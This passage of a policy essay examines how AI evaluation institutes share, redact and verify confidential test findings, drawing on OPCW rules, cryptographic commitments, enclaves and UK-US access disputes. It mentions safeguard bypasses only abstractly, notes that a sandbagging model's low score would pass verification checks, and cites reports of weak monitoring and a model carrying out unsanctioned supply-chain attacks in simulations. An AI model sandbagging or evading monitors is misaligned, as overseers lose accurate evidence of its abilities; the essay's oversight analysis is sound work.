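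- **A public statement.** Everyone can read what the evaluators covered, the overall result and its limitations.

This scheme mainly protects trade secrets, and it is less suited to secrets that are dangerous methods. The designation body needs to know whether the evaluators did good work, and a court may need to know whether the developer was negligent, but neither usually needs the exact bypass. A biology institute could keep such details in a separate annex and show it only to people whose decisions depend on it. The scheme does ensure that the company is never the only party that knows about bad results.

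| | Frontier Model Forum | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | People learning how to misuse a model | Companies losing trade secrets or hiding evidence |
| Basis for sorting | The type of information and the test result | What each audience has to do |
| Who sees an exact bypass | The developer, the evaluator and others who need it for a decision | The company and the designation body, plus a regulator or court if the company must correct something |
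| What the public sees | An outline of the method, headline findings, limitations and usually the model's name | A structured statement of scope, result and limitations |
| When access widens | After a repair or a set time, such as 12 months | No timetable |
| Foreign governments | Possibly among the "relevant government agencies" | No role of their own |
| Who settles a dispute about secrecy | Nobody named | An arbitrator for access and a panel for findings, but nobody specifically for secrecy |

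The gap concerning foreign governments matters most for the February proposal. Indonesia's health ministry, for example, could join the Forum's trusted network only by invitation. Under the audience-based scheme, it would probably receive only the anonymous trends and the public statement.

### Who decides when they disagree?

An evaluator may want to publish a paragraph that the developer says is too dangerous, even though both accept that the finding is correct. A panel that checks findings can't settle this dispute, and more access wouldn't help because the evaluator has already seen the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid companies to suppress findings, but they acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection proprietary information needs. The protection must be strong enough that companies aren't discouraged from sharing information, but not so strong that they can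 withhold whatever they like.

Contracts currently determine which findings go to whom, and their terms differ. SecureBio decides for itself what is hazardous. It checks whether the material belongs to the BioTIER refusal set, an existing collection of biology content for models to refuse, or consults academics, civil society groups and governments. Developers can flag only confidential business information. By contrast, when METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, the company could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The disputes over whether embedded evaluators may publish are also about this power to remove information.

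One option is to have different people decide depending on the reason for secrecy. A developer knows whether a training detail is a trade secret, but it may know less than a virologist about whether a laboratory detail is dangerous, and it has an interest in exaggerating the need for secrecy. An arbitrator could handle the commercial claims, and a small panel of biosecurity specialists, paid by neither side, could rule on hazards within a few days. While the panel deliberated, the institute would publish everything except the disputed passage and say that it had withheld something. It would wait for the ruling because nobody can take back a published method, and a week's unnecessary delay usually does little harm.

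This would work less well against a government. If the institute is part of a ministry, officials may want to classify a finding, and a specialist panel is unlikely to have the power to overrule them.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans to release a closed model called Heron in three weeks. An institute finds a reliable way past its biology safeguards and tells the developer the same day. The developer fixes the weakness before release, and a retest finds no way past the safeguards. The table follows the Frontier Model Forum's tiers where they apply. The tiers don't cover repairs, so the last row is a suggestion, as are some of the later moves.

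| Item | Day 1 | After the repair | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's name | Private | Public | Public |
| Risk level | Trusted network, without the name | Public, for both before and after the repair | Public, with any correction |
| Test method | Trusted network | Outline public; details stay in the network | Details public if they are harmless and the institute has stopped using those questions |
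| Threat model | Trusted network, or private if the possible harm is extreme | One general sentence public; the rest unchanged | Unchanged unless specialists reassess it |
| Exact bypass | Private | Private, or a few evaluators in the network if it no longer works on any available model | Specialists review it; the public gets a general description at most |
| Fix | None yet | Public learns that a fix exists and how the retest went; other developers get an outline | Outline public if it wouldn't help attackers |

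On day 1, the institute tells members of the network only that a forthcoming model has a serious weakness. That is enough for other developers to recheck their safeguards and for governments to pay attention. But only a few companies make the strongest models, and if everyone expects one of them to launch something in three weeks, members will probably guess which company it is. The institute may have to limit this first notice to members it would trust with the company's name.

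The same bypass might work on other companies' models. The institute should test it on the models it can access, then privately tell each developer whose model is affected. Those developers need the details to decide how to respond, so the Forum's private tier can include them even though they compete with Heron's maker.

If the developer releases Heron before finishing the repair, the public statement should say that the safeguards have a known weakness, without describing it. OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Such a notice may attract attackers, but it also tells governments and business customers that they shouldn't rely on the safeguards yet.

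The threat model is the item that changes least. Repairing Heron doesn't change the underlying biology, and a plan that no longer works with Heron may work with another model. Twelve months is therefore a reasonable point to review whether the threat model should stay secret, but it shouldn't be released automatically then. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. That deadline puts useful pressure on companies, but publishing a working route to biological weapons is too dangerous a way to punish a slow developer.

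If Heron were an open-weight model, the "after the repair" column would never apply to copies that people had already downloaded. Under a 12-month limit, the institute would then disclose a method that still worked on those copies.

Something similar to the Heron case has already happened, though it came to light much later. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software filters that screen a model's use. Anthropic retrospectively revised its assessment of known chemical and biological threats for the worse, although the rating did not rise above "low". A public risk level should therefore carry a date, and whoever issued it should correct it prominently if it proves wrong.

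### What institutes publish now

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its findings in different ways. It named Mythos 5 in its public report on the July hacking incident, and its October follow-up came out on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so readers could compare the two accounts. For tests before release, the public often learns the institute's findings from the developer's safety document, as with GPT-5, and the developer chooses much of the wording. When it can, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

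The British institute also combines results from many models in reports on trends. These let a government see that safeguards are becoming harder to break, for instance, without embarrassing any one developer. But a hospital or ministry can't use a trend to choose between two models.

In the United States, what CAISI publishes depends largely on where a model comes from. In autumn 2025 it published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models tested alongside it complied with 8%. CAISI has not published a similar series of reports on the American models it tests before release.

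CAISI, the American agency, may have an innocent reason for reporting mainly on the faults of Chinese products. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI can test them without asking, whereas it tests unreleased American models under confidential agreements. Foreign readers still can't tell whether its private findings about American models are equally bad. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1, so confidential access doesn't rule out a public report.

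METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that it wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR also stated that the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from any removals it noted in the report.

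In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which METR thought did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR updated its review. METR released both versions of the review and explained the differences, so readers could see the original disagreement as well as its outcome.

### When the missing evidence changes the picture

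The October review is the clearest example of why someone outside the company should see the unredacted version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version.

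They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The examples may have been withheld for security rather than to spare Anthropic embarrassment, since showing what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, and did neither. It has published other awkward facts about itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, lists several, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Still, the public learned about the weaker monitoring only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto.

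In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the results of a deeper investigation it had begun in August. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. They concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. These results were harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

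METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and could say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

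More access will often have this effect, because the most revealing evidence is also the most confidential. How developers use their right to redact therefore deserves closer scrutiny. METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, so even an evaluator that is free to criticise them has a reason to do so gently.

An institute could reduce the suspicion by saying who asked for each redaction and why, giving a reason such as biological hazard, trade secret or national security. METR and SecureBio already say whether missing material affects their conclusions. It would help if they also said in which direction, as the October review in effect did. Readers can learn a good deal from a statement like "The withheld evidence makes the safeguards look weaker", while an attacker learns very little.

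Redactions should also have expiry dates, but what happens on those dates should depend on the reason for the redaction. Leading laboratories replace their models so quickly that figures about a model's training lose much of their commercial value within a year or two. Trade-secret redactions could therefore lapse automatically unless the developer justified renewing them. Information about a biological hazard doesn't become safer with age, so specialists would have to review those redactions each time they were due to expire.

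### How many people can keep a secret?

A finding is more likely to leak if more organisations receive it. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* holders is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 3% for three holders, 26% for 30 and 63% for 100. The 1% is invented, but unless the real figure is far lower, sharing a working bypass across a worldwide network is risky if it has to stay secret for long.

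Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March, attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models. In May, it saw attackers probe its systems and try but fail to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses.

How long a finding must stay secret matters as much as the number of holders. If the developer repairs a weakness within a month, 30 holders have only about a 2.5% chance of leaking it while it still works on that model. An institute can lower the risk by waiting for the repair before it tells most of the network. Waiting doesn't help with threat models, because there is nothing to repair, so the most serious ones should go to fewer people from the start. RAND already limits its detailed ratings of biological tools in this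 way.

Most members don't need the most dangerous details. A health ministry can prepare without seeing the testers' prompts if it knows what kind of attack has become easier and roughly how much expertise an attacker would still need. Institutes could keep most of the benefits of sharing by giving summaries to a large network and methods to a very small one.

### What the public statement has to say

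A bare "pass" for Heron would be true after the repair and nearly useless. Readers wouldn't know that the safeguards had failed at first, how long the testers had or what they left out. A better statement could still be short:

> From 3 to 21 March, the institute tested whether version 2 of Heron could help with biological weapons. It had access to a copy without refusal training. It found one way past the safeguards of the version planned for release. The developer changed those safeguards, and 300 further attempts to get past them failed. The institute did not test Heron with laboratory software. It has withheld the bypass method because it is hazardous and one passage because it contains a trade secret. Neither redaction changes the institute's conclusion, and it will review both next March.

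This follows the public statement that Kalkar and colleagues propose, but adds the redaction notes. Each fact is harmless without the method, and readers can use them together to judge how far to trust the result.

If the statement also gives a risk level, the institute has to define it. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable meaning. One developer may call a risk "low" that another would call "medium", so an institute that tests several companies' models could at least use the same scale for all of them.

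A carefully worded public statement can still mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Whoever approves an institute's public statement should therefore read the private findings first and check that the two give the same impression.

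Kalkar and colleagues want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluators couldn't assess because information was missing. The institute should call evidence insufficient only when its own evaluators lacked the information they needed. METR had seen the evidence for its November conclusion, but its readers had not. In such cases the institute should say that it relied on unpublished evidence, and a second evaluator with the same access should check the conclusion.

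## How confidential findings are protected and checked

When an institute withholds a bypass method, outsiders have to trust that the method won't leak and that the confidential report matches what the testers found. Contracts, locked rooms and legal penalties mainly address leaks. Cryptography can help with the second problem, within limits.

The most complete legal model for protecting confidential findings comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors visit chemical plants and military sites, where they may see production methods that a competitor would pay for. Governments therefore wanted strict secrecy rules.

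### The OPCW's rules

Under the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information given to the OPCW is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General, who runs the organisation, thinks disclosure could damage that state or the working of the treaty. In its detailed policy, OPCW (2017) tells the Director-General to weigh the possible damage, and any advantage disclosure would give a particular person, firm or state, against the needs of verification and the benefits of informing people about the treaty. A state may not use confidentiality to hide a violation.

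The OPCW then assigns confidential information to one of three levels. The last column of this table is only a suggestion for AI.

| Level | Effect of disclosure | OPCW examples | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the treaty, a state or a company | General reports on inspections; routine confidential letters | Figures on how many models needed repairs |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans; unpublished production methods | Detailed test plans; descriptions of a developer's safeguards |
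| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples and laboratory results; site plans; customer lists | A working bypass; the most serious threat models |

A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, while the need-to-know rule determines who may read it. Nobody at the OPCW can see a confidential document merely because of their rank; they must need it for a particular task. Member states, however, have an unconditional right to data showing whether other members are complying, whatever its level. An AI network could use the same distinction. A health ministry might have a right to know that a model's safeguards had failed, even if the full report was Highly Protected.

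The OPCW records who looks at each confidential document and when. Employees normally need a senior colleague's consent to copy a Highly Protected document, and every copy has a number. Inspectors can leave the most sensitive plans and photographs locked up at the site, so they never enter the OPCW's files. They may also have to clean their equipment or change their clothes if these might carry away unrelated secrets.

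Publishing a declassified document requires a separate decision. The Director-General can publish general information about the treaty's work, but needs a state's consent to publish anything about that state. Confidential information can go to an outside body only if the state concerned agrees or the member states' governing bodies approve. They can attach conditions, such as showing a document on a screen during a meeting without handing out copies.

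Sending documents securely to the OPCW used to be slow. Under the OPCW (2008) procedure for governments, a diplomat made an appointment at its headquarters and handed the document to two members of staff. The OPCW asked governments not to use email, post, couriers or fax. In 2014 it introduced an electronic alternative, the Secure Information Exchange System (SIX). According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 69 states had registered by April 2026, with 137 active users between them, and 11 designated laboratories also used it.

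That is only about a third of the treaty's 193 members, nearly 12 years after the launch. By late April, 30 of the 72 governments' annual declarations for 2025 had still arrived by other means. Only 9% of the users were from Africa. An AI network that sent urgent warnings through a system like this would need to help its poorer members join, or they would receive them last.

### When somebody breaks the rules

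The OPCW's Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality or if there is enough evidence of one. During the investigation, the OPCW can suspend an employee or cut off their access. The investigators write a full report for those directly involved, and a version without confidential details that any member state can request.

The penalties for a breach depend on who was responsible. Current staff face the usual disciplinary measures. The OPCW can censure former staff, bar them from future jobs or take away certain financial benefits. In serious cases, the Director-General can waive a person's legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW itself isn't liable for its staff's breaches, which would probably worry an AI developer whose trade secret had leaked.

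A commission handles disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity and may not hold any other post in the organisation. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states in a dispute can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision.

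The best-known test of these rules followed a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. Two inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, disagreed with the OPCW's handling of the evidence, and an assessment by Henderson appeared on an activist website in May 2019. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) records that the Director-General ordered an inquiry in July 2019 and that it reported in February 2020.

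Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), a blog post that is harshly critical of the inspectors' claims, describes what followed. The inquiry interviewed 29 witnesses and concluded that both men had deliberately broken confidentiality, but it didn't find enough evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's assessment. The OPCW censured both men. Whelan appealed to an international employment tribunal, which found that the organisation hadn't followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had asked for. The tribunal didn't rule on what happened in Douma.

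The blog post also argues that secrecy made the OPCW more vulnerable to conspiracy theories, because it had assumed that people would trust its experts without seeing their reasoning. Partial leaks can also mislead people. In 2018 Russia's foreign minister read out part of a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. The report mentioned traces of a chemical called BZ, which he suggested was the poison. The OPCW had to explain that the BZ was in a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's work. A leaked transcript from an AI proficiency test could cause similar confusion if the examiner had planted the dangerous skill it showed.

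### What would carry over to AI

With few changes, an institute could adopt the access records, the practice of setting a document's confidentiality level separately from who can read it, and the two versions of a breach report. The ban on using confidentiality to hide a violation would be especially useful. During an OPCW inspection, a state can ask inspectors to protect unrelated secrets, but after consultation it can't make them leave relevant evidence out of their preliminary findings. Developers should have no more power than this over an institute's report.

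The OPCW normally needs a government's written consent to declassify information that the government supplied. It would be a mistake to give AI developers the same power, because they could then keep an embarrassing test result secret for as long as they liked.

The OPCW's timetable is also too slow for AI testing. The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about that state's territory, which is longer than many AI tests last. An institute could avoid the delay by clearing a pool of testers with developers in advance. The Douma inquiry took about seven months, and a developer might replace a model several times in that period. An OPCW document stays classified indefinitely unless its supplier sets an end date, which makes little sense for a bypass that stops working after the next update.

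The biggest difference is how easily people can copy the secret. Numbered copies and locked cabinets are reasonable protection for a thick file of factory plans, but a way to bypass a model's safeguards can be a single sentence that a tester can remember.

### Contracts, vetting and reading rooms

Kalkar and colleagues recommend combining non-disclosure agreements with "data vaults", which are controlled environments that restrict what people can copy or keep. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers who want data from large online platforms to show that the access and time they request are necessary and proportionate. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues would ask the body that designates evaluators to make that judgement.

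Controlled rooms and computers work best for secrets that take up a lot of space. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If the institute limits its outgoing connection to one megabyte per second, a thief would need nearly 12 days to send the file out, and somebody should notice in that time. The same limit wouldn't protect a 12-word prompt. Similarly, a guarded room can stop an evaluator from taking a developer's training records away, but the evaluator will still remember a clever idea they read there.

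A non-disclosure agreement gives people a reason to keep quiet and lets the developer sue if they don't. It can't make a published bypass secret again, and it doesn't bind a thief who never signed it. Enforcing it against someone in another country may also be slow. Vetting can identify people with obvious conflicts of interest or a history of carelessness, but a person's circumstances and loyalties may change afterwards.

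The threat of losing a designation can deter an evaluator that depends on it from leaking, provided that someone can work out who leaked. An institute could give each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the recipient. This won't help if the recipient paraphrases the document or describes a safeguard bypass from memory.

### People who report suppressed findings

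Secrecy rules can also deter someone from speaking up when they know that a company or institute has hidden a bad result. The OPCW counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, "regardless of the intention or the consequences". Its investigators consider motives and damage when they judge how serious a breach was, but that gives little reassurance to an employee deciding whether to speak.

A dispute at OpenAI showed how hard these cases are to judge from outside. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking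 out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule about sensitive information while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce that rule more readily against people who annoy its managers. To judge, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages to METR and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. Either way, employees who deal with evaluators now have a reason to be more guarded, which makes outside testing worse.

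Existing law doesn't solve the problem. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within their company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list. In Britain, the business committee has complained that protection for AI whistleblowers is inadequate.

An institute's secrecy agreements should therefore name someone outside its management, perhaps a retired judge with security clearance, who may receive any finding in full. Employees of the institute, the developer and other evaluators could go to that person without breaching their agreements. The agreements would forbid retaliation and set a deadline for a reply. If the deadline passed without one, the employee could tell the public that a dispute existed, but still couldn't publish the bypass. This would give people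 a safe way to report a cover-up without treating every leak as whistleblowing.

### Registering a report without publishing it

A hash commitment could let the judge check whether somebody had altered the report. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different code. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces a code of 64 characters, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same code.

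The institute would use it like this:

1. It finishes the report, *R*, and generates a long random number, *r*.
2. It joins the two together and calculates the code *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *R*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
3. It publishes *c* in a dated public register, and keeps *r* and *R* secret.
4. When it later releases *r* and *R*, anyone can repeat the calculation. If the answer is *c*, this is the report that the institute registered.

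The random number stops people from guessing the report. If a standard form has only two entries that vary, a risk level from one to five and a number of bypasses from 0 to 20, there are 105 possible reports. A rival could hash them all in a fraction of a second to see which one matched the register. If the institute adds a random 256-bit number, the rival has to try up to 2^256 numbers for each possible report, which no computer can do.

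Redacting even one word of a report changes its code. To allow for redactions, the institute can hash each paragraph separately, together with its own random number, and then hash the list of paragraph codes to get one code for the whole report. Later it can publish most of the paragraphs with their random numbers, but only the codes for those that are still secret. Readers can then check that the published paragraphs are unchanged and that the missing ones are in the right places.

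A match proves that the institute had this exact text by the date in the register, but the text may still be wrong. A dishonest institute could register both a favourable and an unfavourable report, then reveal whichever suited it, so the register should allow only one entry for each numbered test. A commitment cannot force anyone to release a report, so the institute should leave copies of *r* and *R* with the judge or another institute, in case it loses them or later refuses to reveal the report.

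### Testing inside secure hardware

A developer may not want to give an institute its model, and the institute may not want the developer to see its questions. Some processors can create a sealed area, often called an enclave, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A test in an enclave would go as follows:

1. The developer and the institute inspect a test program and agree on what it will reveal, such as one overall score.
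2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates its hash. It signs the hash with a secret key whose authenticity the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Both sides check the attestation to make sure that the enclave contains the agreed program.
4. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the institute does the same with its questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
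5. The program runs the test, then releases the score with hashes of the model and questions. The enclave signs the result and erases everything else.

If the hardware is sound, the result proves that the agreed program tested a model on a set of questions, that each matches its stated hash, and that the test produced the stated score. The developer doesn't learn the questions, and the institute doesn't learn the model's parameters. Someone still has to check that the model on sale has the same hash as the tested model to confirm that the result applies to it.

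Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this kind, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), and ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. Llama 3.1's weights are public and didn't need protection, but the trial showed that the steps work together on a real language model.

The hardware can fail, however. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key could forge an attestation that makes an ordinary computer look secure. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer has if it hosts the test on its own premises. Neutral premises with guards and tamper-evident seals would be safer, so the hardware can't entirely replace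 an institute's locked rooms.

Secrecy also limits what the testers can learn. If the program outputs only a score, they can't check the transcripts for cheating or follow up on a strange answer with a new prompt. If it outputs the transcripts, the developer may want to see them too, and they contain the test questions. Enclaves are therefore best suited to the first, automated round of testing.

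### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove something about a secret without revealing the secret, and without relying on special hardware. The secret here is the model's parameters:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the parameters, much like the commitment to a report. It can't later substitute another model without breaking the match.
2. The institute sends its questions, and everyone agrees on how to mark the answers.
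3. The developer runs the model and converts each step of the calculation, including the marking, into equations.
4. It produces a proof that parameters matching the commitment satisfy all the equations and lead to the stated score.
5. The institute checks the proof, which is far quicker than repeating the calculation and doesn't require the parameters.

Many systems catch cheating by turning the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the checker picks one point at random from *N* possibilities, a false polynomial has at most a *d*/*N* chance of passing. If *d* is about a billion, or 2^30, and *N* is about 2^254, that chance is no more than 1 in 2^224. The proof also contains random masking, so the values the checker sees reveal nothing about the parameters.

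A valid proof shows that the committed model got the stated score on the stated questions under the agreed marking rules. The proof doesn't reveal the model to the institute, but the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them, so the institute can't safely reuse those questions. The institute should receive the developer's commitment before sending the questions, because the developer could otherwise train the model on them first.

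The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took under 15 minutes to prove a full pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes a question, a test as long as the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test would take about 80 hours on one machine.

That would be tolerable, but the strongest models are much larger. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model that used a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours per question, or more than eight months for the whole test. Many machines could share the work. But a model makes at least one pass per answer, and often thousands if it reasons at length, so the total work could be far greater. Proof systems also tend to work with whole numbers, so the developer may have to prove a score for a slightly rounded version of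 the model.

| Method | What stays secret | What a valid check proves | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The report, until its release | Nobody has changed the report since the institute registered it | That the institute wrote an honest report |
| Secure hardware | The model and the questions | The agreed program ran on the stated model and questions, and gave this result | The chip, its manufacturer and the building's security |
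| Zero-knowledge proof | The model, but not the questions | The committed model got this score on these questions | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

### A valid proof of a bad test

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help a beginner grow a virus, but tests it with 300 questions from a school biology textbook. Secure hardware could prove that the right model was tested, and a hash could prove that nobody altered the report. The result would still be almost no evidence of whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. A sandbagging model's low score would also pass these checks, because the model did produce those answers.

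A relevant expert therefore has to read the questions and the model's answers and decide whether the test suits the danger. That person will learn some of the secrets these methods are meant to protect. An institute could register its test plan and report, run the automated questions in an enclave, and then invite one or two vetted specialists from another institute to read the plan and a sample of transcripts in a guarded room. The specialists would sign a short public opinion on the quality of the test, including any disagreement, and the institute that ran the test could not edit it.

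## How national institutes share results with each other

An institute that wants a foreign specialist to read its transcripts needs an agreement with the specialist's institute. No treaty provides one, so institutes rely on memoranda, an informal international network and the cooperation of developers. They can share methods, results or access to a model, and a country that receives one doesn't necessarily receive the others.

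| What an institute shares | What the recipient can do with it | Who has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as questions and scoring rules | Run the same test on any model it can reach | Usually only the institute that wrote them | The international network's guidance for outside evaluators |
| Results | Prepare for a danger without repeating the test | The institute, and the developer if the results contain its secrets | The joint British and American report on OpenAI's o1 |
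| Access to a model | Ask its own questions | The developer and, in practice, the developer's home government | Britain's tests of GPT-5 before release |

Access to a model is the most valuable thing for an institute to share because the recipient doesn't have to trust anyone else's test. It is also the hardest to share, since the institute doesn't own the model.

### Britain and the United States

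The British and American institutes have shared all three. In April 2024 their governments signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding, under which they planned to develop common methods, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model. By the end of that year the institutes had jointly tested a Claude model and o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, including some on biology, and they published the findings together.

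In August 2026 Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that the partnership was "very robust" because Britain belongs to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement between five English-speaking countries. Within weeks of his comment, Britain's early access to American models was in doubt.

### The American request of September 2026

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had for the first time left the British institute out of its tests before a release. Anthropic announced that only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

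On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. An American official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the British institute had missed, so if the official is right, earlier American reviews must have left the institute enough time to test as well.

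The stated aim of securing American systems first is a sensible reason to test a model with strong hacking skills early, but Britain has just as good a reason, because it has its own hospitals and power stations to protect.

British access didn't stop completely. On 28 September the institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The paper describes tests the institute ran before the model's public release, with the filters for hacking switched off. The institute may have finished these tests before the White House made its request.

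On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, and that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither the president's representatives nor two of the companies immediately answered questions from Reuters. By December the British institute had published further hacking tests, again run with safeguards disabled, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI was evidently still cooperating, though the institute may have run those tests after release.

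The order of events is not fully clear. Butcher calls the September request an order and says it led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic withheld the model about two weeks before anyone reported the request. The White House may have spoken to the company privately before then. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models.

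### Access that depends on goodwill

No law or contract guaranteed Britain's access, so nobody broke one when Britain lost some of it. Britain got the access back informally too, apparently after a minister with good connections in Washington settled the matter in 17 days. A minister from Kenya or Indonesia would probably have had less success, and Britain still has no published terms to rely on if the White House changes its mind again.

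Other institutes can still test a model before release if the American institute goes first, provided it leaves them enough time. Suppose a developer allows 30 days for testing before release. If the American review takes ten, the British institute has 20 days left, which is enough for its first two rounds of tests. If the review takes all 30, the British institute can test the model only after release. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time or by reserving a minimum number of days for the second institute. A written agreement wouldn't stop a government from withdrawing, but it could require the government to give notice and a reason.

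A government whose institute relies on another country's goodwill for access could also become reluctant to criticise that country. There is little sign of that in this case. The day after news of the reversal, Narayan was due to give a speech saying that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. A smaller country with more to lose might be more careful.

A country that receives a confidential result often can't pass it on. Intelligence services commonly require a partner to get the original owner's consent before sharing information with a third country, and developers' contracts can impose a similar condition. Britain may therefore be unable to tell Kenya something useful about an American model without risking its own access.

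### What the international network has shared

The wider network has mostly shared methods. At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said its work might include joint tests and sharing the results of members' own evaluations "as appropriate", wording that lets each member decide whether to share any results at all.

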